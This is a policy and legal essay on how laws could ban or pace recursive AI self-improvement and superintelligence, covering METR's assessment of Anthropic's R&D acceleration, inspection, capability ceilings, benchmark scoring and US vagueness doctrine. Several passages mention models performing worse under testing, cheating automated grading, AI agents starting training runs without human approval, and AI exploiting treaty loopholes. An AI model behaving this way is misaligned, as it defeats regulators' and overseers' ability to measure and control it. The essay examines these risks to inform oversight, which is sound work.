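The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That might mean the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than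 its competitors do.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is responsible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". The assessment therefore describes people working much faster with AI, which is still some way from Good's machine. Anthropic would probably comply with a clause banning research in which no human makes the decisions, but it might violate one that capped the speed-up at 1.5.

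Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but a court could not convict anyone on that implication. The published figures also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with its models already scoring close to the maximum.

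Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document made this claim with less certainty, and METR calculated from one of the indicators in it that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If crossing the threshold had been a crime, whether executives went to prison could have depended on a difference of 0.03, though the measure's margin of error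 was many times larger.

### Twice as fast at what

A speed clause also has to specify which speed must not double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers' work must have sped up far more than the models' overall progress.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI models improve through both better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the rate of software progress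 varies with the square root of the researchers' work. Tripling that rate therefore takes nine times as much work. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the tenfold figure would be hard to reach. By the earlier formula, AI working 20 times faster than people would have to do about 95% of researchers' work. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close, but such reports are poor evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people calibrate their answers to similar surveys poorly.

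The same laboratory might be working two, three or ten times faster, depending on the measure. A prosecutor under S.5493 could choose the tenfold figure to show that a model "greatly" accelerates research, and the defence could choose a figure of 1.4. Growth in the models' measured ability is the best basis for a legal limit, because testers can repeat the measurement and this growth is what the public has reason to worry about. But this measure shows an acceleration only after the better models exist.

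### Coding, chips, tuning and safety research

Much ordinary technical work involves AI that helps to make AI. The table applies each of the four possible lines to some of it.

| Activity | Does the AI alter itself? | Does it design a successor? | Does it work without a human deciding? | Does it speed up AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help at an AI company | No | Partly | No | Yes, perhaps greatly |
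| Chip design | No | No | No | Slightly |
| Automated tuning | No | Partly | Yes, during the search | Slightly |
| Safety training with AI feedback | Arguably | Partly | No | Possibly |

A coding assistant does the same things for a bank as for an AI laboratory, so a ban should apply to the laboratory's use of the assistant, not to its sale. Otherwise the seller would have to find out what every customer was programming. One programmer who accepts suggestions is no danger, but much the same product can be used to run 3,000 agents that write, run and revise training code overnight.

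AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses Gemini models to write and test algorithms, shows how small a self-improvement can be. In 2025, the company announced that AlphaEvolve had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting training time by 1%, and had simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Taken literally, this is AI improving its own successors, so a clause that set no minimum effect would have made this work a crime.

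Developers have long used programs to tune neural networks automatically, trying hundreds of settings and keeping the best. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network propose designs for others, and trained 12,800 of them in a single search. No person chose between those designs, but the result was a narrow system, an image classifier. A drafter can protect this kind of work by exempting searches that use less than a set amount of computation or that can produce only narrow systems.

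Safety research is the hardest kind to classify. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. The purpose was to make the model less harmful, but developers can use almost the same procedure to make a model better at mathematics. An exemption for research with a safety purpose would therefore give every laboratory a reason to describe its work that way. A better rule would permit the research if independent tests afterwards find no more than a small rise in general ability. That rule would still block some useful projects, which people who hope AI will help solve the problem of controlling superintelligence will consider a serious drawback.

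These cases suggest a fairly short clause. It could make it an offence to let an AI system, without a named person's informed approval, start a training run for a general model above a set size, change what such a model is trained to do, or assign the finished model to further AI research. Coding help, chip design and small-scale tuning would stay legal. The clause would not slow research much, so a drafter worried about the speed of research as well as loss of control would have to add a limit on growth.

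### What an inspector could observe

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI research to inspect, because they use thousands of chips for weeks. Scher and colleagues propose that monitors check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. That check would work less well for automated research, which consists largely of running existing models, plus many small experiments. From outside, it could look like a company serving its customers. An inspector would have to read the AI agents' logs and the history of changes to the company's code, which usually records who or what wrote each change.

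Approvals are easier to fake on paper than in conversation, so an inspector could pick ten training runs at random and ask whoever approved them what each was for, what the alternatives were and what would have led to a refusal. Staff who had signed without reading would struggle to answer. The inspector could also check what the agents are permitted to do. If an agent's account can start a large training run without a person's credentials, the company's promise of human approval gives little assurance.

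A speed limit requires more of the inspector, who needs a history of test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power and headcount, and some way to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR had access to much of this and could still only narrow its estimate to between roughly 1.3 and 3. Controlled trials, in which some staff work without AI, are getting harder to run because many programmers now refuse to do certain tasks without it. The measurement problem also seems to be getting worse, judging by the title of a report that METR published two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

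METR also had access only with Anthropic's permission. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable partway through, and METR acknowledged that it might later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. A statutory inspector should have a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill, and a court should be able to see trade secrets in a closed hearing. Otherwise a company could avoid a speed limit by withholding the evidence.

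Some legislators would start by measuring AI self-improvement. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would have the government track it through NIST. The bill would not ban anything, but a few years of consistent data would provide the missing baseline for a later limit on the speed of self-improvement.

### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bipartisan safety bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft followed about two weeks later.

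Such a limit avoids most of the definitions that a ban on RSI needs. It applies whether an AI altered itself, designed a successor or only wrote code, and even if the gains did not come from AI at all. Coding assistants, chip design and automated tuning stay legal as long as the models do not improve too quickly. If the loop that Good described did begin, the developer would have to slow down as soon as the results appeared in the tests.

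The government would still have to prove the rate. If the limit were 1.5 times the pace of 2024 and 2025, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would barely support a finding that Anthropic had exceeded it, and the company's lawyers would cite the 1.4 that METR estimated from all developers' models. If the limit were 2 times that pace, the same interval could not establish either a breach or compliance. Estimates this imprecise can justify ordering a company to pause and submit to further tests, but they cannot justify a prison sentence.

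An annual rate limit has two other weaknesses. A laboratory could make no visible progress for 11 months and then produce one very large jump, so the limit should also apply to the improvement from one model to the next. A company far behind might improve at three times the usual pace merely by catching up with its rivals. To avoid punishing it, the law could apply the limit only to models near or beyond the best existing ones.

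Competition from abroad is a common objection to slowing down at home. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would fade as its laboratories caught up. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

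Timing is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act because, according to Hashim and colleagues, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progressed at twice its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years. A drafter could shorten the wait by fixing the rate at an interim figure on the day the Act is signed and letting the regulator replace it later.

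Even a well-enforced growth limit does not ban superintelligence. A laboratory that would have reached it in two years at double the old rate would still legally reach it in four years at the old rate. A permanent ban needs a fixed level of ability that no developer may exceed, and the growth limit can only give inspectors time to notice how close a model has come to that level.

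## Measure whether a system is over a capability ceiling

A capability ceiling is a level of measured ability that no permitted system may exceed. To enforce one, a regulator must choose tasks, find out how well people do them, get the best performance out of the system, mark the results and decide whether the score is too high. Suppose a law sets the ceiling at 80% success on an exam of 200 professional tasks. Each of the regulator's steps can change a system's score by several points, which is often enough to change the verdict.

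### Choosing the tasks

The exam is a sample of the work the law covers, and what a score of 80% means depends on how the regulator picks that sample. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, includes only questions that leading AI models got wrong when they were tested on them (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam was released in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, largely because the questions had been selected this way. A ceiling of 80% on such an exam would mean 80% of the questions that earlier models had failed, which doesn't correspond to any particular level of human ability. A regulator can avoid this problem by drawing tasks at random from a defined body of work, such as the jobs that a group of engineering and law firms completed the year before.

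Exams also become less useful as models improve. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, reports that language models now score above 90% on popular tests. Such tests can still show that a system is over a ceiling set at a score of 80%. But they can't show whether a system is over a ceiling set far above today's models, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one would both score close to 100%. Measuring that requires tasks that no existing system can do.

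Leaked questions cause a different error by inflating scores. If a share *c* of the questions leaks and a model memorises the answers, a model with a true success rate of *p* will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If a fifth of the exam leaked, a legal model with a true rate of 76% would score about 81%, which is over the line. A regulator should therefore publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest secret. When METR tests open models, it similarly protects its private tasks by using only hosting companies that keep no record of them.

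### Setting the human baseline

If the law compares AI with people, the regulator has to test people too. Qualified people are expensive, so published baselines are often small. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, had five annotators answer the same 300 questions. They averaged 85%, with individual scores from 84% to 87%. Such a narrow range can make the baseline look more precise than it is, because five similar people can score alike and still differ from the public, or from psychologists.

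Small samples are even less suitable if the law refers to top practitioners, as the higher grades in *Levels of AGI* do. A random sample of five practitioners has a 59% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of their profession. A regulator would need to sample 29 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 299 for a 95% chance of including someone from the top hundredth. It would need still more to estimate the score at which the top hundredth begins.

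The people also have to work under fair conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a careful approach. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Even so, METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert takes, because contractors start with less background than people doing similar work in their own jobs. A baseline that understates human ability lowers the ceiling, which bans more systems.

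### Getting the system's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses software to give the model tools and manage its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and afterwards checks whether the limit on the model's output was too tight. This usually takes at least one or two weeks.

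Test conditions can affect a capability measurement more than the choice of model. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model without letting it write out its reasoning, and found that it could probably do half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The restriction does not explain the whole gap, because the two results come from different sets of tasks. But a statute that did not specify the test conditions would allow either figure to be used.

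Running time needs the same attention. Suppose a model scores 60% when testers spend $10 on each task, 68% at $100 and 76% at $1,000. A regulator who stopped at $1,000 would find the model under the ceiling. But the trend suggests it would score 84%, which is over the ceiling, at $10,000, and a large company could easily spend that on an important task. The law should specify a budget close to what a determined user would spend, and the regulator should also test at several lower budgets. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the regulator has not found the model's best performance.

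### Marking the results

A computer can grade a task that has a checkable answer, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The grading still needs supervision, because a model may get the marks without doing the task. METR searches its runs for such cheating, both automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to re-score the suspicious ones. Under a ceiling, a cheating run should not count as success at the task, but the regulator should record it, since tricking the grading software may take the kind of skill that the law restricts.

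Other work needs a judge, and human judges are inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence of this from ordinary education. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In computing, 28 graders who used the same marking guide hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work.

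AI judges can do about as well as human judges on some tasks. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how robots deal with people in everyday situations. Its AI judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the items checked, which is similar to how often the annotators agreed with one another.

Random marking errors lower the average measured score of a system near a high ceiling. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones. A system with a true success rate of 82% will score, on average, 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18%, or about 76%. Because the system gives far more good answers than bad ones, wrongly rejected answers outnumber wrongly accepted ones, and its score falls below the ceiling. The regulator can correct for this by having experts re-mark a sample of answers to estimate both error rates.

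### Average or consistent performance

The regulator also has to decide what counts as success when a model gets a task right on some tries and wrong on others. This choice can make a large difference, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) showed with questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on the exam, which Google released on 24 November and which has 544 questions in families of four close variants.

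*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, the five models solved every family.

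These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But the gap between the scores would arise on any exam. A system with a 90% chance of success on each independent try at a task will succeed on all four tries about 66% of the time, and on at least one of the four about 99.99% of the time. Under a ceiling of 80%, the system would be legal if the law counted a task as passed only after four successes in four tries, and illegal if one success was enough.

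Kelly and colleagues care about consistency because people need to know which tasks they can safely give to a model. A hospital buying a diagnostic system should want the same information. But a capability ceiling is meant to stop dangerous systems, and a consistency score would let through one that is dangerous but erratic. Someone who uses AI to look for a flaw in a bank's software can run it a hundred times and needs only one success.

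A ceiling should therefore use the chance of at least one success in several tries wherever a user could recognise a success and easily try again. Where a failed attempt would raise the alarm, as with deceiving a security guard, the single-try rate is fairer. Consistency might also be a ground for prohibition, because a system that rarely makes mistakes can carry out longer plans, but inconsistency should never be enough to clear a system.

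### The safety margin

Even on a well-designed exam, a system's score depends partly on luck. If its true success rate on the kind of work the exam samples is *p*, its score on *n* independent tasks has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 200 and *p* = 82%, that is 2.7 percentage points. Under the binomial distribution, this system will score below the 80% ceiling about 20% of the time, and a system with a true rate of 78% will score at or above it about 28% of the time.

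A regulator who considers a missed superintelligence far worse than a wrongly banned product can require a score well below the ceiling. The hardest illegal system to catch is one just above 80%, so the pass mark should be low enough that such a system passes only 5% of the time. A normal distribution has 5% of its values more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. For a ceiling *c*, the margin is therefore:

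margin = 1.645 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

With *c* = 80% and *n* = 200, the margin is 4.7 points and the pass mark is 75.3%, so a system would pass with 150 or fewer correct answers. The table shows how the margin changes the results.

| True success rate | Legal? | Chance of passing without a margin | Chance of passing with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 75% | Yes | 95% | 55% |
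| 78% | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Just above 80% | No | 50% | 5% |
| 82% | No | 23% | Under 1% |
| 85% | No | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Because of this margin, a system with a true rate of 78% will fail more than four times out of five, although it is legal. To be 95% sure of passing, a company has to keep the true rate down to about 70%. A longer exam reduces this problem, but slowly. Cutting the margin to two points takes about 1,080 tasks, and cutting it to one point takes about 4,330. Running the same 200 tasks more often doesn't help much, because that evens out luck in the attempts but not in the regulator's choice of tasks.

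The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. If the 200 tasks come in 50 families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent tasks, and the margin rises to 7.4 points. This problem arises in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the 228 tasks in METR's main collection belong to only 79 families.

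The 5% applies only to a single exam. If a company could test a system just above the ceiling on ten fresh exams and submit only the lowest score, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The regulator should combine the results of all the exams instead.

### The ten-domain AGI score

An exam of 200 tasks needs a principle for choosing which abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) bases its choice on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten areas of mental ability, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

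| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These appear to be the latest scores available. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still used the 2025 table.

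A fixed list of domains makes the score harder to manipulate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can declare AGI by testing only what a system does well, because the ten domains were chosen before anyone saw its results. The list would also stop a developer from staying under a ceiling by testing only what its system does badly. The paper criticises the AGI definition for not stating whether a system must act on its own or need only perform when prompted.

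Other critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for speed but be unable to store any new memories, and doubts that it would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also challenges the simple average. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that a zero in any domain makes the total zero, which would give GPT-5 a score of 0% instead of 57%.

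That is a reasonable way to judge whether a company has achieved AGI, but it would make a ceiling easy to evade. A system could excel at everything else and remain legal because it couldn't store memories. Its operator might then connect it to an ordinary database, which would make up for much of the missing memory. The simple average is safer, since a system with nine perfect scores and one zero still gets 90%. But a system could also stay under an average by being very strong in a few areas and weak in the rest, so a drafter should add separate limits for the most dangerous domains.

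The scale has a more basic defect for a ban aimed only at superintelligence, because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a later model that could prove famous conjectures would score no higher there. A law could use the score to prohibit AGI, but a score of 100%, like level 5 of *Levels of AGI*, would not show how far a system had surpassed people.

### METR's time horizon

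METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum. It measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It is not the time the AI takes, which is typically several times shorter. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes.

To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, records whether the AI succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *p* the AI's chance of success, the curve is:

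log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here α reflects the AI's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero. If β is 0.6, for example, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours, so a law has to specify the success rate as well as the task length. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

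On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's summary of press reports, the leading models' horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

Estimated human times were already a weakness of the previous task collection. People typically made about four attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times were missing most often for the long tasks that matter most for a ceiling. METR (2026) had them for only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more.

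*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this affects the results. METR normally averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones makes tasks look harder for people and raises the AI's horizon by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether one model is over a fixed line.

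Saturation makes measurements of a single model much worse. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A court could hardly use that result to decide whether the model exceeded a 24-hour ceiling. METR later warned that the tasks it had at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

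In better conditions, the uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, according to METR (2026). With a ceiling of 40 hours, a safety margin of that size would stop any model that measured more than 20 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the margin would stop developers about 3.6 months before they reached the ceiling. That is a short time, but stopping early could still be expensive for a company that has just trained the model.

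The choice of tasks can affect the result far more than these errors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how well AI does the work that OpenAI and Google staff give it. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and the METR-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-based figures from other benchmarks, but METR also says that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones.

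A ceiling based on time horizons therefore has to come with a published description of the tasks. METR's tasks mainly cover programming, machine learning and computer security, so they are useful for a ban on automated AI research but are a poor measure of general intelligence. Even within programming, the difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nobody knows how the difficulty changes for tasks that take people a year.

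### Why a ceiling is harder to police than a minimum standard

Most safety tests set a minimum. A car maker has to show that its brakes stop the car within a certain distance, so it provides good tyres, a skilled driver and a dry road. If the car fails, the maker loses a sale, so it works hard to find out what went wrong. Under a capability ceiling, a developer gains from a low score and has no reason to help the tester look for a higher one. Models may also perform worse when tested than in ordinary use.

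Testing a ceiling also differs from testing brakes in what the results can prove. A system's real ability is its best performance under any method of using it, but testers can measure only its best performance under the methods they try. Apart from luck and marking errors, they can therefore underestimate its ability but not overestimate it. Underestimating brakes is safe, but underestimating a system could let it pass when it is over the ceiling. A single success can prove that a system has an ability, but no number of failures can prove that it lacks one. The safety margin of 4.7 points does not cover this error, because it allows only for chance in the sample.

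A regulator could estimate a further margin by checking how much users have improved the scores of models it tested a year earlier, using better instructions and tools. If the ceiling was 80% and the typical gain was six points, the pass mark would fall from about 75% to 69%. The regulator should use a larger margin if gains varied a lot between models, since half the models would gain more than the typical amount.

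It would also help if the regulator gave several independent teams access to the model and paid them a bonus for each point by which they beat the official result. A company's customers are another source of evidence, because the company wants them to believe its product is capable. If a model scores 70% on the official exam but customers get far better results on similar work, the regulator should test it again.

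Full access to the company's records would reduce the problem but not solve it. In its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR noted that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations, so an inspector who saw everything could still be unsure. The law therefore has to specify in advance whether a system is permitted when the evidence is unclear. If every system is permitted until testers prove it too capable, the uncertainty will mostly benefit the developer.

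### Judging work beyond human ability

If the ceiling is set near superintelligence, the examiners may be less capable than the system they are testing. But people can often check an answer that they could not have found. Multiplying two large prime numbers to confirm their product is easy, even if finding them from that product would have taken centuries. A spectator who plays chess badly can still see who won. Laboratory tests can show whether a protein binds to its target even if nobody understands how an AI designed it.

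Machine-checked proof is the strongest example. Lean made it possible to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, and it can check proofs of any length, however unfamiliar their ideas. A regulator could include unsolved mathematical problems in the exam and trust the marking completely, provided that experts had confirmed that each formal statement expressed the intended problem.

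A verified proof establishes only that a statement is true, so the regulator would still need records of the run to judge the system's ability. Machine checking also doesn't help with tasks that have no formal statement, such as planning a military campaign or choosing a research direction. If a system failed to prove a theorem, it might have been close, or the theorem might have been unprovable.

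Suitable problems are also scarce. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a set of ten research-level questions, of which the best model answered "six or seven" correctly. If the legal ceiling were 65%, one disputed answer would determine whether that model was legal. Ten questions are also too few, because a score of six out of ten is consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%.

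Computers can generate harder problems in larger numbers if the program generating them already has the answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses sequences built from hidden rules, with language models instead of people as its reference point. Examinees see the first few terms of each sequence. Of the 151 items generated, 107 were valid, and the rest failed because their descriptions did not consistently reproduce the sequence. This kind of exam could measure ability above the human level, but it tests one narrow kind of reasoning. A court could learn little from a high score about whether a system could run a company or overpower a government.

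Work that depends on judgment remains the hardest to grade. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff could make that judgment because they are experts and the designs were worse than their own. If a future system produced designs far better than theirs, they might have trouble telling an excellent design from a merely convincing one. Using another AI to grade the designs would not yet solve this, because models in the same study were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

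The regulator can test some abilities by waiting for results. It can ask a system for a thousand forecasts and count how many come true, or try its proposals for a factory on a small scale and measure the output. But a useful forecast may take a year to resolve, and the system would have to stay contained until then. If no outcome will ever show whether a judgment was right, the ceiling has to be low enough that human experts can still tell good work from bad. A higher ceiling would have to cover only abilities that a machine or an experiment can check.

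## Turn the definition into enforceable law

A test result has no legal effect until a statute gives it one. The drafter still has to decide how exact the prohibition should be, what a defendant must have known, who may change the line, and who loses when the evidence is unclear.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A rule specifies in advance what the law forbids, such as driving above 70 mph. A standard describes a danger, such as careless driving, and a court decides afterwards whether a particular act fits that description. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a rule, while the UK bill's ban on systems that can overcome the authorities is a standard. Traffic law needs both, because a driver doing 69 mph in thick fog is dangerous even though they are obeying the speed limit.

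Timing favors writing a ban on superintelligence as a rule, such as a FLOP limit, rather than as a standard. An official can apply a FLOP limit before a training run starts, while a court usually applies a standard after the event, which may be too late. Timing matters more here than the work of writing and applying the law, which favors a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when people do the same kind of thing often. Only a few companies train the most advanced models.

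A developer can obey a rule exactly and still build something dangerous, and AI may make such loopholes easier to find. *Treaty-Following AI* lists loopholes among the obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, because a state's AI agents might exploit them whether or not they were ordered to.

S.5493 uses both methods. Its permanent ban relies on a description, but its temporary pause would apply to any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. During the pause, a company could check whether a large training run was legal by calculating how many operations it would use. The description would matter mainly for smaller models, existing models, and anything built after the pause.

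### The presumption in Article II

Article I of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website forbids countries to "seek to develop" superintelligence. Enforcing that ban would normally require proof of purpose, and any laboratory can claim an innocent one. Article II removes the need for that proof by presuming the prohibited purpose once a developer exceeds the treaty's numerical limits without authorisation.

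If a car company secretly used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a driving model, the treaty would treat the run as an attempt at superintelligence, and Article II would give the company no way to prove otherwise. This is harsh but defensible, because the company could have asked for permission. The full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets the treaty's agency authorise runs of that size for self-driving vehicles.

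A developer can stay under the compute limit and still be guilty. Article I bans superintelligence "by any means", so a laboratory that deliberately built one with only 10^21 FLOP would defeat the treaty's purpose, even though Article IV allows runs of that size without oversight. Inspectors would then have to prove the laboratory's aim from ordinary evidence, such as emails. The limit handles most cases with little effort, and the description of superintelligence covers developers who find a way around the limit.

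An American criminal statute could not simply copy this presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected an instruction telling jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. If intent is part of the crime, the prosecutor has to prove it. A judge may let jurors infer one fact from another, but under *Ulster County v. Allen* (1979) the inferred fact must more likely than not follow from the proven one. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million, and many firms would pay that for ordinary commercial reasons, so an inference that a firm was seeking superintelligence would probably fail this test.

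The drafter can avoid the problem by defining the basic offence as knowingly training a model above the limit without authorisation, whatever the purpose. The longest sentences would apply only if prosecutors also proved that the defendant was trying to build a superintelligence.

### Fair notice and S.5493

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law as "void for vagueness". In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court said that a law denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence must "necessarily guess at its meaning". A vague law doesn't tell people what they need to know before they act, and it lets police, prosecutors and juries decide case by case what counts as a crime.

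Courts tolerate less vagueness in laws with criminal penalties, and the penalties in S.5493 are severe. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill also covers attempts to "circumvent" the pause, so a company that deliberately stopped a run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations might not know whether it had broken the law.

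The bill's comparison with humans is vague, but a jury would apply it to a real system with real test scores. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) left room for such laws. The clause that the Supreme Court struck down for vagueness covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was high enough. The Court did not object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of what somebody actually did.

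Other parts of S.5493 are weaker by that distinction. Judging whether a system could destroy humanity requires imagining both an attack and the defences against it. Whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence depends on inventions nobody has made. Unless the bill's list of six traits is complete, that clause looks much like the one in *Johnson*.

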